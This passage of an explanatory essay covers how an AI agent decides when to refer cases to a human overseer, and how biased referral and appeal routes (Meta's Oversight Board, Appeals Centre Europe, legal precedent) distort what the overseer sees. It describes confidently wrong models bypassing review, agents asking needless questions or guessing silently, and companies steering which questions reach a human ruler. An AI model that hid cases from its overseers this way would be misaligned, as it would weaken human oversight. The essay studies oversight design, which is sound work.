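If the AI's probabilities are accurate, the manager would approve 86% of all requests but approves only 63% of those she sees. An AI that used 63% as its starting estimate for a new request would be too cautious. It would do better to treat her rulings as answers to hard questions. Missing the clear cases then does little harm, because the AI can already predict nearly all of them. This holds only if the cases that look clear to the AI really are clear.

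### Confident mistakes about novel cases

In the door log case, the AI might match the daughter's request to the rule about emergency contacts and put p at 0.995. Even with L = 100c, the expected loss from sending the log is only 0.5c, so the AI sends it. The mistake is in the AI's estimate of p. Raising L does not help much, because at this level of confidence the AI would ask only if L were more than 200c, and it would then also ask about every routine request with the same score.

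*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies "unknown unknowns", cases in which a model is highly confident and wrong. In one example, an image classifier is trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour perfectly separates the dogs from the cats in these pictures, so the classifier may learn to use only colour. It would then confidently label a white dog a cat, and a search for low-confidence cases would miss the error.

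Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that such errors cluster, as they would with white dogs. Their method groups a model's confident predictions by their features and confidence scores, has a person check some from each group, and then directs more of the checking to groups where errors turn up. Clustering makes the errors easier to find once somebody looks, but it can also keep a whole kind of case off a docket that includes only cases the AI doubts. If the AI mistakes one sedated tenant's case for a routine one, it will probably do the same with the next, and no ruling will lower its confidence that such cases are routine.

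Language models make confident errors even on questions they can answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then put the same questions in a slightly different setting, such as a message from a child with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of these errors had confidence above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Models trained to follow instructions were more confident in their errors. About 20% of one base model's errors had a confidence of at least 0.5, while about 20% of its instruction-trained version's errors had at least 0.9. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, from 9% to 43%, across models and measures of certainty.

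These were small models by current standards, and the questions were not novel. Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded errors in which the model was confident without knowing the answer, which are closer to the door log case. Their figures show that a model can be confident and wrong even under favourable conditions, but not how often this happens in novel cases.

Lin and colleagues found similar evidence in agents. They recorded four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared in later steps.

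One possible remedy is to recreate the missing opponent by having the AI produce several answers and refer the case to a human if they conflict. *CONTRA* (2026) compares ways for coding agents to decide what to ask. Methods that left the decision to the model often missed necessary questions, while a method that looked for differences in behaviour among several generated programs asked many unnecessary ones. The paper's own method, which tries to filter out the unnecessary questions, had the best balance with all four agents tested, including one built on GPT-5.5. But answers from one model can share a mistake. Simhi and colleagues found that confident errors also persisted under semantic entropy, one of their three measures, which is based on how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning.

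### Asking about unfamiliar cases

An AI could instead ask whenever a case is unlike any that a human has ruled on, even when it is confident. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves what such a rule can achieve.

In this model, the AI meets T cases in turn. A list of n numbers, called features, describes each case x. The AI either takes an action or asks a mentor, who shows it the action m(x) they would take. Let μ(x, y) be the chance that action y avoids catastrophe in case x, where a catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T cases is the product of these chances. The AI never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor. It aims to be almost as safe as the mentor over the whole sequence while asking about a shrinking share of cases.

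To learn anything about a case without asking, the AI must be able to carry a ruling over from a similar one. The researchers call their assumption about this local generalization. For some constant G and any two cases x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ G × (distance between x and x′).

If the AI treats case x as the mentor treated case x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most G times the distance between the two cases. Suppose the manager has approved releasing 30 days of door logs, and the next request is identical except that it covers 33 days. If G is 0.001 per day, following the precedent adds at most 0.003 to the risk of catastrophe.

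The algorithm starts with a set of weighted candidate policies. For each case, it draws a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, to propose an action. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and reduces the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently from the mentor. It also looks up past cases in which it asked because nothing similar was on record and the mentor chose the action now proposed. If even the most similar of these cases is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

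A past ruling permits the AI to act only if it supports the proposed action. The AI may send a log because the manager approved a similar disclosure, but a similar refusal would not give it permission.

The distance rule requires the docket to cover the cases but not to represent them in proportion. For each case the AI decides alone, one nearby ruling limits the added risk, regardless of how common that kind of case is or why the earlier one reached the manager. In the earlier example, 12 refusals about tenants who were at home misled the AI because it relied on the mix of cases in the record. Under the distance rule, the first request about a sedated tenant would be far from all 12 refusals, so the AI would have to ask before refusing or sending the log.

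The docket will be unrepresentative in a new way. The AI asks about the first few cases of each kind and then stops, so a kind that arises once a year may supply as many precedents as one that arises every hour. Approval rates in such a docket would be a very poor guide to how often humans would approve the cases that arise in practice.

### What the theorems promise

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any AI whose rate of asking falls toward zero will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided.

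A numerical version of the argument shows how small risks add up. Suppose there are a million cases, each described by a number between 0 and 1, and G is 1. Divide this range into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action that reveals nothing about the others. An AI that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most 1,000 sections. It must guess in the other 9,000, and it will be wrong about 450,000 times. Because the sections are narrow, each wrong action adds a risk of only 0.000025 on average. But the AI's chance of getting through all the cases safely is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%.

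The positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of answers. If this number is finite and the cases are not too concentrated in a small region, the AI's added risk over all T cases shrinks toward zero as T grows, and so does the share of cases it refers. If the class meets a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension, the guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even one an adversary chooses.

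In the proof, random questions limit the number of mistakes and the distance check limits the harm from each, so the full guarantee needs both.

The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), extends the result to situations in which one action affects which cases come next. It also shows that the distance check can be added to any learning algorithm that does well when mistakes are recoverable. The paper compares the AI with a mentor who starts from the same place but follows their own path, so the AI's shortfall includes everything it loses after an irreversible mistake. The AI's average shortfall per step still goes to zero, as does the rate at which it asks for help.

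Both results compare the AI with the mentor. If the mentor's policy is dangerous, the AI will learn to be about equally dangerous. The proofs also assume that the mentor's policy never changes.

### The price of many features

The number of questions rises steeply with the number of features. Getting a ruling at every tenth of one feature's range takes about 10 questions. With two features it takes 100, and with ten features it takes 10 billion.

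In the sequel, the limit on the number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the share of cases referred falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table applies this formula without its constants, one of which can grow with the number of features.

| Features (n) | Share referred with a million cases | Growth in cases needed to halve that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 2 | 10% | 64 times |
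| 5 | 32% | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 53% | about 4 million times |

These figures illustrate a worst-case limit and do not forecast a real workload. Requests to a housing company probably fall into fairly few clusters, and the AI would not need rulings for combinations that never arise. Plaut and colleagues also suggest that a set of existing decisions could replace many of the questions. But they say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it requires heavy computation.

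Measuring distance is a more basic difficulty. The algorithm needs the true distance to the nearest relevant ruling. Knowing that distance is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, as the sequel acknowledges, and nobody has such a detector. If the measure gives too much weight to colour, the white dog is close to the white cats and the AI does not ask. If the measure ignores whether the tenant can be consulted, a request about a sedated man looks the same as one about a man at home. A distance rule can therefore fail on the same novel cases as an uncertainty rule, though the AI's confidence no longer determines whether it asks.

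Sharp lines also cause trouble. Local generalization implies that when two nearly identical cases have different right answers, confusing them does little harm. This is plausible for 30 and 33 days of logs but not for a rule that changes on a person's eighteenth birthday. The sequel supposes that the risk of cancer from a spot on an X-ray jumps at 3 millimetres, and answers that a good description of the cases would place spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres far apart. But whoever supplies that description must already know where the line is, and finding the line is often the reason for asking the manager.

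The two rules therefore work better together. The uncertainty rule can lead the AI to ask about cases near a known line, where there are many precedents but they conflict, and the distance rule can lead it to ask when it is confident but has no precedent to support it. A designer could have the AI refer a case if either rule calls for it, though this would take more of the manager's time.

### How often deployed agents ask

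The best public figures on how often an AI asks a human come from coding agents, which write and run software for a user. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. The rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

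Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports more favourable results. In 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. An account of these data by the software company Cosmic puts the rate on the most complex tasks at 16.4% of turns. Baumann and colleagues call their own rate surprisingly low by comparison. Part of the gap may reflect the mix of tasks and users, since Anthropic drew on its whole customer base.

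The agent asks more often on harder tasks, as the uncertainty rule recommends, but this doesn't show that it asks about the right things. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. We also can't call a rate of 3% too low without knowing how many turns needed a question. Much of the pushback concerned faulty work that no question would have prevented.

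In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. The agent had misread the developer's intention in 27% of the episodes. In 44% of those, the request had left out something important and the agent had filled the gap with a plausible guess, such as endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages. So a question might have helped in about 12% of the recorded episodes. This estimate is rough, because the model that labelled the causes agreed with human experts only 72% of the time. The estimate also leaves out wrong guesses that developers fixed without comment or never noticed.

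Uncorrected wrong guesses could be much more common outside programming, because the people affected there, like the sedated tenant, often cannot watch the agent.

Even when coding agents ask questions, few of those questions would produce useful precedents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information in 21% of cases, and to request passwords or access in 12%. Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, which is the kind of question the manager would have to answer about the door log.

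## Checking who can send a case to a human, and why they would

When an AI acts without asking, a person can still send the case to a human. That person may be a user who appeals, a company that wants guidance, or an outsider who objects to something the AI allowed. These people usually have a stake in the answer, unlike an AI that refers its doubtful cases. Some care only about the case at hand, while others want a rule that will help them for years.

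### Repeat players and one-time parties

In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter published *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer call it perhaps the most influential article in the study of law and society in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*. Galanter contrasted "repeat players", who go to court often, with "one-shotters", who rarely do. When a person hurt in a car crash faces an insurance company in court, the injured person is a one-shotter and the company is a repeat player.

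The injured person wants compensation and has little reason to care how courts treat the next crash. The insurer will face thousands of similar claims, so it can afford to lose money on one case to get a better rule for the rest. It settles cases that might set a precedent against it and fights those that might set one in its favor. Galanter expected precedent to favor repeat players like the insurer as a result, even if every judge is impartial.

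The argument is plausible but hard to test. In *A Classic at 25*, Lempert objected that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation, or even that the "haves" clearly come out ahead there. Repeat players also tend to be richer and hire better lawyers, so their victories alone can't show that they shaped the rules. The modern evidence on unequal stakes at trial is similarly thin.

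A one-time party may also have a repeat player on its side. Depoorter and Rubin's *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process* describes work by Paul Rubin and Martin Bailey on American injury lawyers. Each client has one case, but the lawyers have a lasting interest in larger awards and share information through a national association. When one-time users appeal an AI's decisions, a designer should therefore ask whether anybody is organising the appeals.

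### Who cares about the rule

Galanter's insurer faces somebody with no stake in the rule. In 1977 the economist Rubin worked out what happens with the other combinations of parties too. He wanted to explain why judge-made rules might become efficient, meaning they keep the total cost to both sides low, even if judges never aim for this.

Suppose a rule makes factories pay when their soot dirties the washing at nearby laundries. Over the coming years the rule will cost one factory $100,000. The opposite rule would cost the laundry next door only $60,000, because it could dry its washing indoors. The current rule is therefore inefficient.

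If both sides expect many more disputes, a settlement cannot give the factory what it wants, since only a court can change the rule. Say they agree that a trial has a 50% chance of changing it, which would save the factory an expected $50,000 in future disputes and cost the laundry an expected $30,000. Together they expect to gain $20,000, so they will go to trial unless their combined legal costs are higher. If the two figures were swapped, the rule would be efficient, a trial would leave them $20,000 worse off together, and they would settle. Parties therefore keep litigating inefficient rules until a judge changes them, while efficient rules survive.

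Now suppose that only the factory expects more disputes. It will challenge the rule even if the rule is efficient, because neither side any longer counts the laundry's future losses when they bargain. Once a court rules for the factory, the challenges stop, because a laundry that objects cares only about the damage to its own washing, and the factory can pay for that. The rule therefore changes to favor the repeat player and stays that way.

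If neither side expects another dispute, nobody has a reason to pay for a better rule. The two sides settle, and the existing rule survives whether it is good or bad. George Priest argued in 1977 that bad rules may still return to court more often, because an inefficient rule makes each dispute more expensive and larger disputes are more likely to go to trial. But as Depoorter and Rubin note, William Landes and Richard Posner pointed out that a court may strengthen a bad precedent instead of overturning it.

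Most complaints about an AI resemble the dispute in which only one side cares about the rule, because the company will face the same question thousands of times and the user perhaps once. Suppose the housing company wants its AI to send door logs to relatives, since refusals create work for the support desk. As long as the manager rules against disclosure, the company has a reason to keep bringing her new cases. Once she rules in its favour, it has a reason to settle every later complaint. In the record, the question would then appear to have been disputed and resolved, although nobody with an interest in the opposite rule had taken part.

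### Keeping the rule unclear

In Rubin's account, parties who care about the future go to court, but Parameswaran and Samuel (2025) show in *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants* that the same concern can also keep a party out of court. In their model, a ruling that clarifies the law typically benefits defendants, so plaintiffs settle or abandon their claims even when going to court would cost them nothing.

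Clarity can favour one side, for example when uncertainty has been making the other side cautious. Suppose landlords may release some number of days of door logs to relatives, but nobody knows whether the limit is 10 days or 50. Careful landlords release 10. If a court sets the limit at 30, they can safely release three times as much, and a tenants' group that brought the case has lost the protection its members had while the limit was unclear. The group might do better to accept an apology and leave the question open.

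Some plaintiffs are regulators, and a regulator that repeatedly settles or drops its claims may look captured by the industry it regulates. Parameswaran and Samuel make this connection to regulatory capture, and predict that regulators are most likely to behave this way when they take a long view. Defendants who take a long view instead create test cases by deliberately provoking disputes that the plaintiff would otherwise have let pass.

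Rubin's model and this one give different predictions about repeat players because they rest on different assumptions about what a party gains from a ruling. A party will seek a ruling if it expects to gain from one and avoid it if it benefits from doubt. An AI company could be in either position. If unclear rules force its AI to refuse profitable requests, the company has a reason to arrange a test case with sympathetic facts, such as a devoted daughter and a plainly dishonest carer. (Sepehr Shahshahani has modelled how a litigator chooses which case to bring first.) If unclear rules leave the AI free to act, the company has a reason to keep the question from reaching the manager.

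Depoorter and Rubin, drawing on Depoorter's own work, add that a campaigning group may bring a case it expects to lose, because a sympathetic loser attracts publicity and may persuade legislators to change the law. So the decision to pursue a case is weak evidence that whoever brought it expected to win.

### Appeals from one side only

Even without strategic behavior, a docket becomes lopsided if ordinary users appeal when they are unhappy and only one kind of decision makes them unhappy.

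Suppose an AI receives 100 borderline requests. It allows 50 and refuses 50, and it is wrong in 10 of each. Users appeal 60% of the wrong refusals and 20% of the right ones, and nobody appeals when the AI allows a request. The human ruler therefore sees 14 cases, and she overturns the 6 wrong refusals and upholds the 8 right ones.

The AI's mistakes were evenly balanced, but every correction favours permission because the 10 wrong allowances never reach her. The corrections are still worth having, because if the AI applies them to another 100 requests of the same kind, it will make 14 mistakes instead of 20. But 10 of those 14 will be wrong allowances, and it will allow 56 requests where she would have allowed 50.

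The AI would do more damage if it drew a broader lesson. The human ruler overturned 43% of the refusals she saw, though only 20% of all refusals were wrong. If the AI took 43% as its error rate, it would start allowing many requests it had been right to refuse. The 8 refusals she upheld would restrain it somewhat. But it has no rulings on requests it allowed, so it cannot learn from appeals that it allows too much, however many she hears.

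Which way the rulings lean depends on who can complain. In the door log example, tenants complained about disclosures and nobody complained about refusals, so the manager's corrections all favoured refusal.

Letting outsiders challenge allowances would help, but perhaps not much. If they noticed and challenged 2 of the 10 wrong allowances, the human ruler would make 8 corrections, 6 toward permission and 2 toward refusal. She would know that both kinds of mistake exist, but she would still see wrong refusals three times as often as wrong allowances.

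Letting only one side send cases to a human is worse when human rulers differ and users can choose among them. *Litigation and the Evolution of Legal Remedies* (Fon and Parisi, 2002) models a system in which plaintiffs alone decide whether to bring a case, and judges differ in how willing they are to extend the law. Both sides have equal stakes, so neither is a repeat player with an unusual interest in the rule. Yet plaintiffs bring borderline claims only before judges likely to favour them. As Depoorter and Rubin explain, the generous judges get more chances to expand the law than the strict judges get to limit it, and later judges start from the expanded version. They add that the effect is weaker where courts do not reveal how each judge voted. For an AI company with several human rulers, assigning appeals at random would remove much of the problem.

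### How cases reach Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads, created the Oversight Board to review some of its decisions about what people may post. The Board's members are independent of Meta, which funds them through an irrevocable trust. Meta must follow their rulings on individual posts but can decline the policy changes they recommend.

The Oversight Board's *How we do our work* describes two ways a case can reach the Board. Users can appeal to it once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals, and Meta can refer cases itself. Meta says it refers cases that are both significant, with severe, large-scale or publicly important effects, and difficult, with strong arguments on both sides. The Board then chooses which of these appeals and referrals to hear.

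At first, users could appeal only if Meta had removed their content. They had sent more than 20,000 appeals by the time the Board announced its first six cases in December 2020. In April 2021 the Board began to accept appeals against content that Meta had left up, so users could also bring it cases where Meta had wrongly allowed a post. According to the Oversight Board's *2022 Annual Report*, 92% of that year's appeals asked Meta to restore content and 8% asked it to remove somebody else's. This is probably because people whose posts are removed know what they have lost, while people harmed by a post may never see it, and those who do must spend time on content that isn't theirs.

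| Year | Cases submitted | Referred by Meta | Decisions | Meta overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,290,942 | 21 | 12 | 75% |
| 2023 | 398,597 | 39 | 53 | About 90% |
| 2024 | 558,235 | 8 | 65 | No figure given |

These are the Oversight Board's own counts. The figures for the last two years come from its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) and *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

Meta's referrals are a tiny share of submissions but can be a large share of the docket. Of the 12 decisions in 2022, five concerned cases from Meta and seven concerned cases from users. Roughly one Meta referral in four led to a decision, compared with one user appeal in 184,000. (These rates are approximate because some decisions concern cases submitted the year before.) Meta's cases may have fitted the Board's purpose better, since Meta was looking for significant and difficult ones. But whoever controls a route that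 leads to a decision this often has considerable influence over which questions become precedents.

Meta also determined which decisions users could appeal. In late 2022, while examining Meta's removal of a British drill music video, the Board discovered that Meta had not offered some users an appeal they were entitled to. The missing appeals were for certain decisions that Meta's internal specialists had made on escalated cases. Since Meta sends its more sensitive questions to these specialists, the missing appeals were probably not a random sample. In early 2023, Meta promised to let users appeal such decisions.

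Suspended accounts are another example, because users could not bring these cases to the Board themselves, however many had the same complaint. The Board upheld former President Trump's suspension from Facebook and Instagram in May 2021, but it did not go on to regularly review account penalties, which had long frustrated users. It planned a pilot of such reviews for 2026, and Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* reported that Meta was expected to refer a case about an account that January. According to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), the Board had agreed by March 2026 to review Meta's approach to disabling accounts.

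The Oversight Board chooses last, and under its *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024) it looks for cases that raise important issues for precedent, matter to public debate and affect many people. It also seeks cases from a range of places and languages. It asks users and Meta to consider its priorities, such as elections, armed conflict and hate speech, when they submit cases, so its criteria affect which cases are submitted as well as which it picks.

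This last choice can offset an earlier selection effect. In 2023, 64% of submissions came from Europe, the United States and Canada, and only 2% came from sub-Saharan Africa. The Board has acknowledged that submissions do not match where Meta's users live. Choosing cases at random would have reproduced this imbalance, but more than half of the Board's decisions that year were about what it calls Global Majority countries, broadly those outside Europe and North America.

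### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The Board overturned Meta in about 90% of its 2023 decisions. It doesn't follow that Meta gets 90% of its decisions wrong, or even 90% of those that users appeal.

The earlier example shows why. Let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *w* the chance that a user appeals a wrong refusal, and *r* the chance that a user appeals a right one. The share of appeals that succeed is then

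*e* × *w* / [*e* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *r*].

With *e* at 20%, *w* at 60% and *r* at 20%, the overturn rate is 43%. If users appeal only 5% of right refusals, it rises to 75%. If they appeal right and wrong refusals equally often, it falls to 20%. The AI's error rate is 20% in all three cases, but the overturn rate matches it only in the last, where an appeal carries no information about whether the AI was wrong.

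Meta's cases go through several more filters. The company reconsiders a decision when a user first appeals, and the Board then draws up a shortlist. Meta often reviews the shortlisted cases again and admits a mistake, as it did in 32 of the 50 cases on the 2022 shortlist. The Board found this concerning, though it noted that the sample was small and that it deliberately looks for the hardest cases.

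These late reversals resemble settlements, because Meta concedes before the Board gives a full ruling. In June 2023 the Board began to publish short "summary decisions" about such cases. Of the Board's 53 decisions in 2023, 29 were summary decisions, in which Meta had by definition already reversed itself. If the Board counted all 29 as overturned, it must have overturned Meta in about 19 of the other 24, or 79%, which is close to the previous year's 75%. Most of the apparent rise from 75% to 90% may therefore reflect what the Board published rather than a change in Meta's accuracy.

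The Board and Meta may also apply different standards. The Board considers human rights as well as Meta's policies and sometimes concludes that a policy itself is at fault, so it can overturn a decision even when the moderator applied Meta's rule correctly. An AI that treated every reversal as evidence of careless moderation would misinterpret some of them.

A high overturn rate shows that serious mistakes survived Meta's internal checks, and the rulings can reveal what caused them. To estimate how common mistakes are, somebody would need to review a sample of decisions chosen regardless of who had complained.

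### What changes when both sides appeal

Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the European Union's Digital Services Act, also reviews social media companies' decisions. It hears many disputes about content that platforms left up and, unlike the Oversight Board, does not pick a few important cases. The Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. Where the Centre could examine the content, it overturned 52% of nearly 600 removals and 63% of more than 2,100 decisions to leave content up.

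The Centre's hate speech cases are a real version of the example with 100 requests. It found that platforms had wrongly removed 35 posts as hate speech and wrongly left up 1,006. If only people whose posts were removed could have appealed, the record an AI learned from would have contained just 35 corrections, all in favour of allowing more. Because people could also appeal decisions to leave posts up, nearly all the corrections favour removing more.

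Three campaigning organisations supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up, or nearly half, so the Centre's figures don't show that platforms leave up hate speech 29 times as often as they wrongly remove posts. The Centre agreed with these organisations 68% of the time. By a rough calculation, its overturn rate for disputes about content left up would have been about 58% without their cases.

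These organisations bring cases repeatedly and have an interest in the rules. Many of them seek the removal of particular posts and also collect the results to show regulators where moderation fails. Their involvement biases the sample, but it also brings in cases that nobody else was sending. One of them, the Slovak association digiQ, submitted posts attacking Roma people and other minorities. Most were in Slovak and had either escaped the platforms' automated filters or never been assessed at all. An individual reader might well have scrolled past these posts, and their authors had no reason to appeal. The Centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 84% of the digiQ disputes it could review.

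Even with both channels open, a company can prevent a real ruling on a case by withholding the evidence. The Centre must ask the platform for content that is no longer visible, and if it receives nothing within 30 days, it may decide for the user by default. These default decisions made up 72% of the total. They were especially common for suspended accounts, where the Centre could properly decide fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. It could review the content in about a third of the removal cases it decided, compared with about two-thirds of the cases about posts left up, where the user can sometimes provide a link.

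A default decision favours the user without anyone having judged the user's conduct. An AI that learned from these decisions as though they were ordinary rulings would treat almost every suspension as wrong. When the Centre saw the evidence, it overturned only 35% of suspensions. A referral system therefore needs to preserve the evidence for every decision that somebody might appeal, and to keep procedural outcomes separate from rulings on the merits.

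### The case for choosing cases on purpose

A board that can hear 60 cases a year has good reason to select them rather than draw them at random. Suppose an AI handles 100,000 requests, of which 96,000 are routine. The other 4,000 raise 20 unresolved questions, each 200 times. A human ruler has time for 20 cases. If she draws them at random, on average fewer than one will raise any of the 20 questions. If somebody picks one case for each question, her rulings can guide all 4,000 requests.

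The Oversight Board defends its selection on similar grounds, and some of its cases have had effects far beyond one post. An early case concerned an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, which Meta's automated system had removed for nudity. Meta changed its software in response, and over two 30-day periods the new version kept 3,500 posts about breast cancer from being removed automatically. Another case concerned a cartoon of police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly added it to a bank of forbidden images, so its systems would remove every copy that anyone posted. An error of this kind can affect thousands or even millions of posts, so one ruling about it may be worth more than many rulings on isolated mistakes.

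The Board's overall influence is harder to judge. The Oversight Board's five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, says Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. The 2024 annual report gives 74%, but this includes recommendations still in progress and others that Meta says it already follows. By August 2025, published information showed that Meta had fully or partly carried out 107 of 317, or about a third. That is still a substantial number of changes from very few cases.

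Much of this benefit came from recommendations, which people wrote after investigating why a mistake had happened. An AI given the breast cancer ruling alone would have learned only that one post should have stayed up. Meta learned what to fix from the Board's explanation that the software had failed to account for words in the image. A deliberately chosen docket is therefore most useful when the human ruler says which other cases a ruling should govern. An AI that only counted outcomes would be learning from cases picked for being unusual.

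Choosing cases on purpose also works only for questions that somebody knows about. In the example with 20 questions, the person picking the cases already had a list of the questions. The Oversight Board builds its list largely from what users and Meta send, so setting priorities cannot help it find a kind of mistake that nobody has noticed or has any reason to report.

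## Ruling on an unusual case without making a bad general rule

An unusual case can mislead the human ruler as well as the AI. She usually gives a reason or states a rule along with her decision, based on the one set of facts in front of her. If those facts are unusual, she may decide the case correctly but state a rule that is wrong for most of the cases it will cover.

### Why the case at hand looks typical

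The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes praised the common law because its courts decide the case first and work out the principle afterwards. Many lawyers believe this produces better rules, since judges can see what a rule does to real people. Schauer argues in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that it may often produce worse ones. Holmes had warned that great cases and hard cases make bad law, and Schauer thinks ordinary cases can too.

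A precedent governs a class of cases, even if the ruler only gives a reason. If the housing company's manager releases a door log "because the tenant could not be consulted", her reason applies to every tenant who cannot be consulted.

To choose a good rule, she must therefore imagine who will ask, how often, and what the right answer would usually be across the whole class of cases. She has one real example and must guess at the rest. A perfectly rational ruler would ask how typical the example is. Schauer expects real rulers to assume it is typical because it is the one they can see. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. People who buy insurance a week after a hurricane, for example, tend to overestimate the chance of another.

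Knowing about the habit may not stop it. People's estimates also stay too close to whatever they considered first, an effect known as anchoring, even when experimenters warn them about it. And the striking features of the first case influence which features a ruler looks for when she imagines other cases.

Having to decide the case makes matters worse. The ruler wants to be fair to the people in front of her, so she is drawn to whatever rule gives them the right result. Concentrating on one task also makes people miss things in plain view. Schauer compares judges to pilots who fail to see another aircraft because they are busy with the controls.

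One objection is that a real case also provides information. Schauer answers that last week's hurricane provides information too, yet people still misjudge the risk, so the harm must outweigh the benefit. This is the weakest step in his argument, because most of the experiments he cites concern estimates of how common or how large something is, and writing a rule involves more than that. One real request might inform a manager who has never thought about door logs more than it misleads her.

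The argument is stronger when a rule already exists. Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 99 cases out of 100, and people challenge it only in the hundredth. The ruler sees only the failures, so she may conclude that the rule is broken and replace it with a worse one.

### Two rules from the Supreme Court

Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A city commissioner in Alabama sued the newspaper over an advertisement by civil rights leaders. The errors in it were mostly trivial and had probably done his reputation little harm, but a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court, which had almost no experience with libel cases, ruled that public officials can win a libel suit only by proving that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

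That rule now covers every such suit in the United States. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010) point out in *The Trouble with Cases* that a more typical suit would involve a newspaper that accused a local official of financial wrongdoing. Schauer says only that the same judges would almost certainly have written a different rule without these facts before them, not that the rule is wrong. He notes that no other country adopted the rule in the next forty years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because American law in general protects speech unusually strongly.

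*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) was about which expert witnesses a court should hear. The expert blamed a tyre's failure on a defect in its design and manufacture, although its owners had driven it until it was bald and had repaired it badly more than once. The Court told judges to examine experts more strictly. In Schauer's view, it wrote a rule for bogus experts without any serious data on how many experts are bogus. Strict checks might be worthwhile even if bogus experts are rare, but nobody can judge that without a rough idea of how rare they are.

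Schauer describes his examples as an "existence theorem", meaning they show the distortion can happen and are not a representative sample. He admits that he may have picked them because they were memorable, the same bias he attributes to judges. He then says they suggest the distortion is frequent, but a handful of chosen cases can't show that.

### Rules written after notorious events

Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that writing the rules in advance often fails to avoid the problem, because legislators and regulators also react to single events. The Brady Law, a major American gun control law, is named after President Reagan's press secretary, whom a gunman wounded while trying to kill the president. Yet gun control is mostly aimed at professional criminals and domestic violence. Legislators may know that a famous case is unusual and still feel unable to pass a law that would not have prevented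 it.

Another of their examples is the 2009 arrest of Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates, after he had forced open the jammed door of his own house. Some commentators saw racial profiling, while others saw an unfair attack on a respected officer who taught colleagues how to avoid racial profiling. Neither Gates nor the officer was typical of the people involved in such disputes, but the city appointed a commission to recommend new policies.

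Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006), explains how a notorious event can lead to a bad law. In the late 1970s, chemical waste dumped by a single company leaked into homes at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State. The company could afford to pay for the cleanup. Congress responded with a law that made polluters and landowners pay to clean up contaminated sites to a standard suitable for family homes. Elsewhere, many of the companies responsible were bankrupt, so the remaining ones had to cover their share. The strict standard was also wasteful on empty land.

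Rachlinski argues that Congress erred by fitting its solution to the details of Love Canal, not by paying attention to the case, which may have revealed a real problem. He compares this to overfitting in statistics, where a model matches old data so closely that it predicts new data badly. A company that rewrites its AI's rules after an embarrassing incident runs the same risk, even if no human ruler has decided a case.

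Schauer and Zeckhauser say that a legislature can sometimes avoid building a rule around one case, whereas a court always has a particular case in front of it. They don't conclude that legislation is better than litigation.

### Do earlier cases and other courts correct the mistake?

Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), replies that judges rarely look at one case alone. They read precedents, so a judge who wants to change a sound rule will usually come across at least one case in which it worked. They also look for analogies. Suppose a cave lies under one person's land but its entrance is on another's. Earlier courts gave underground minerals to the owner of the surface, so a judge who compares caves with minerals has to think about underground property in general. Sherwin doubts that analogy is a special kind of reasoning, but thinks the search for analogies helps because it leads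 judges to consider other cases.

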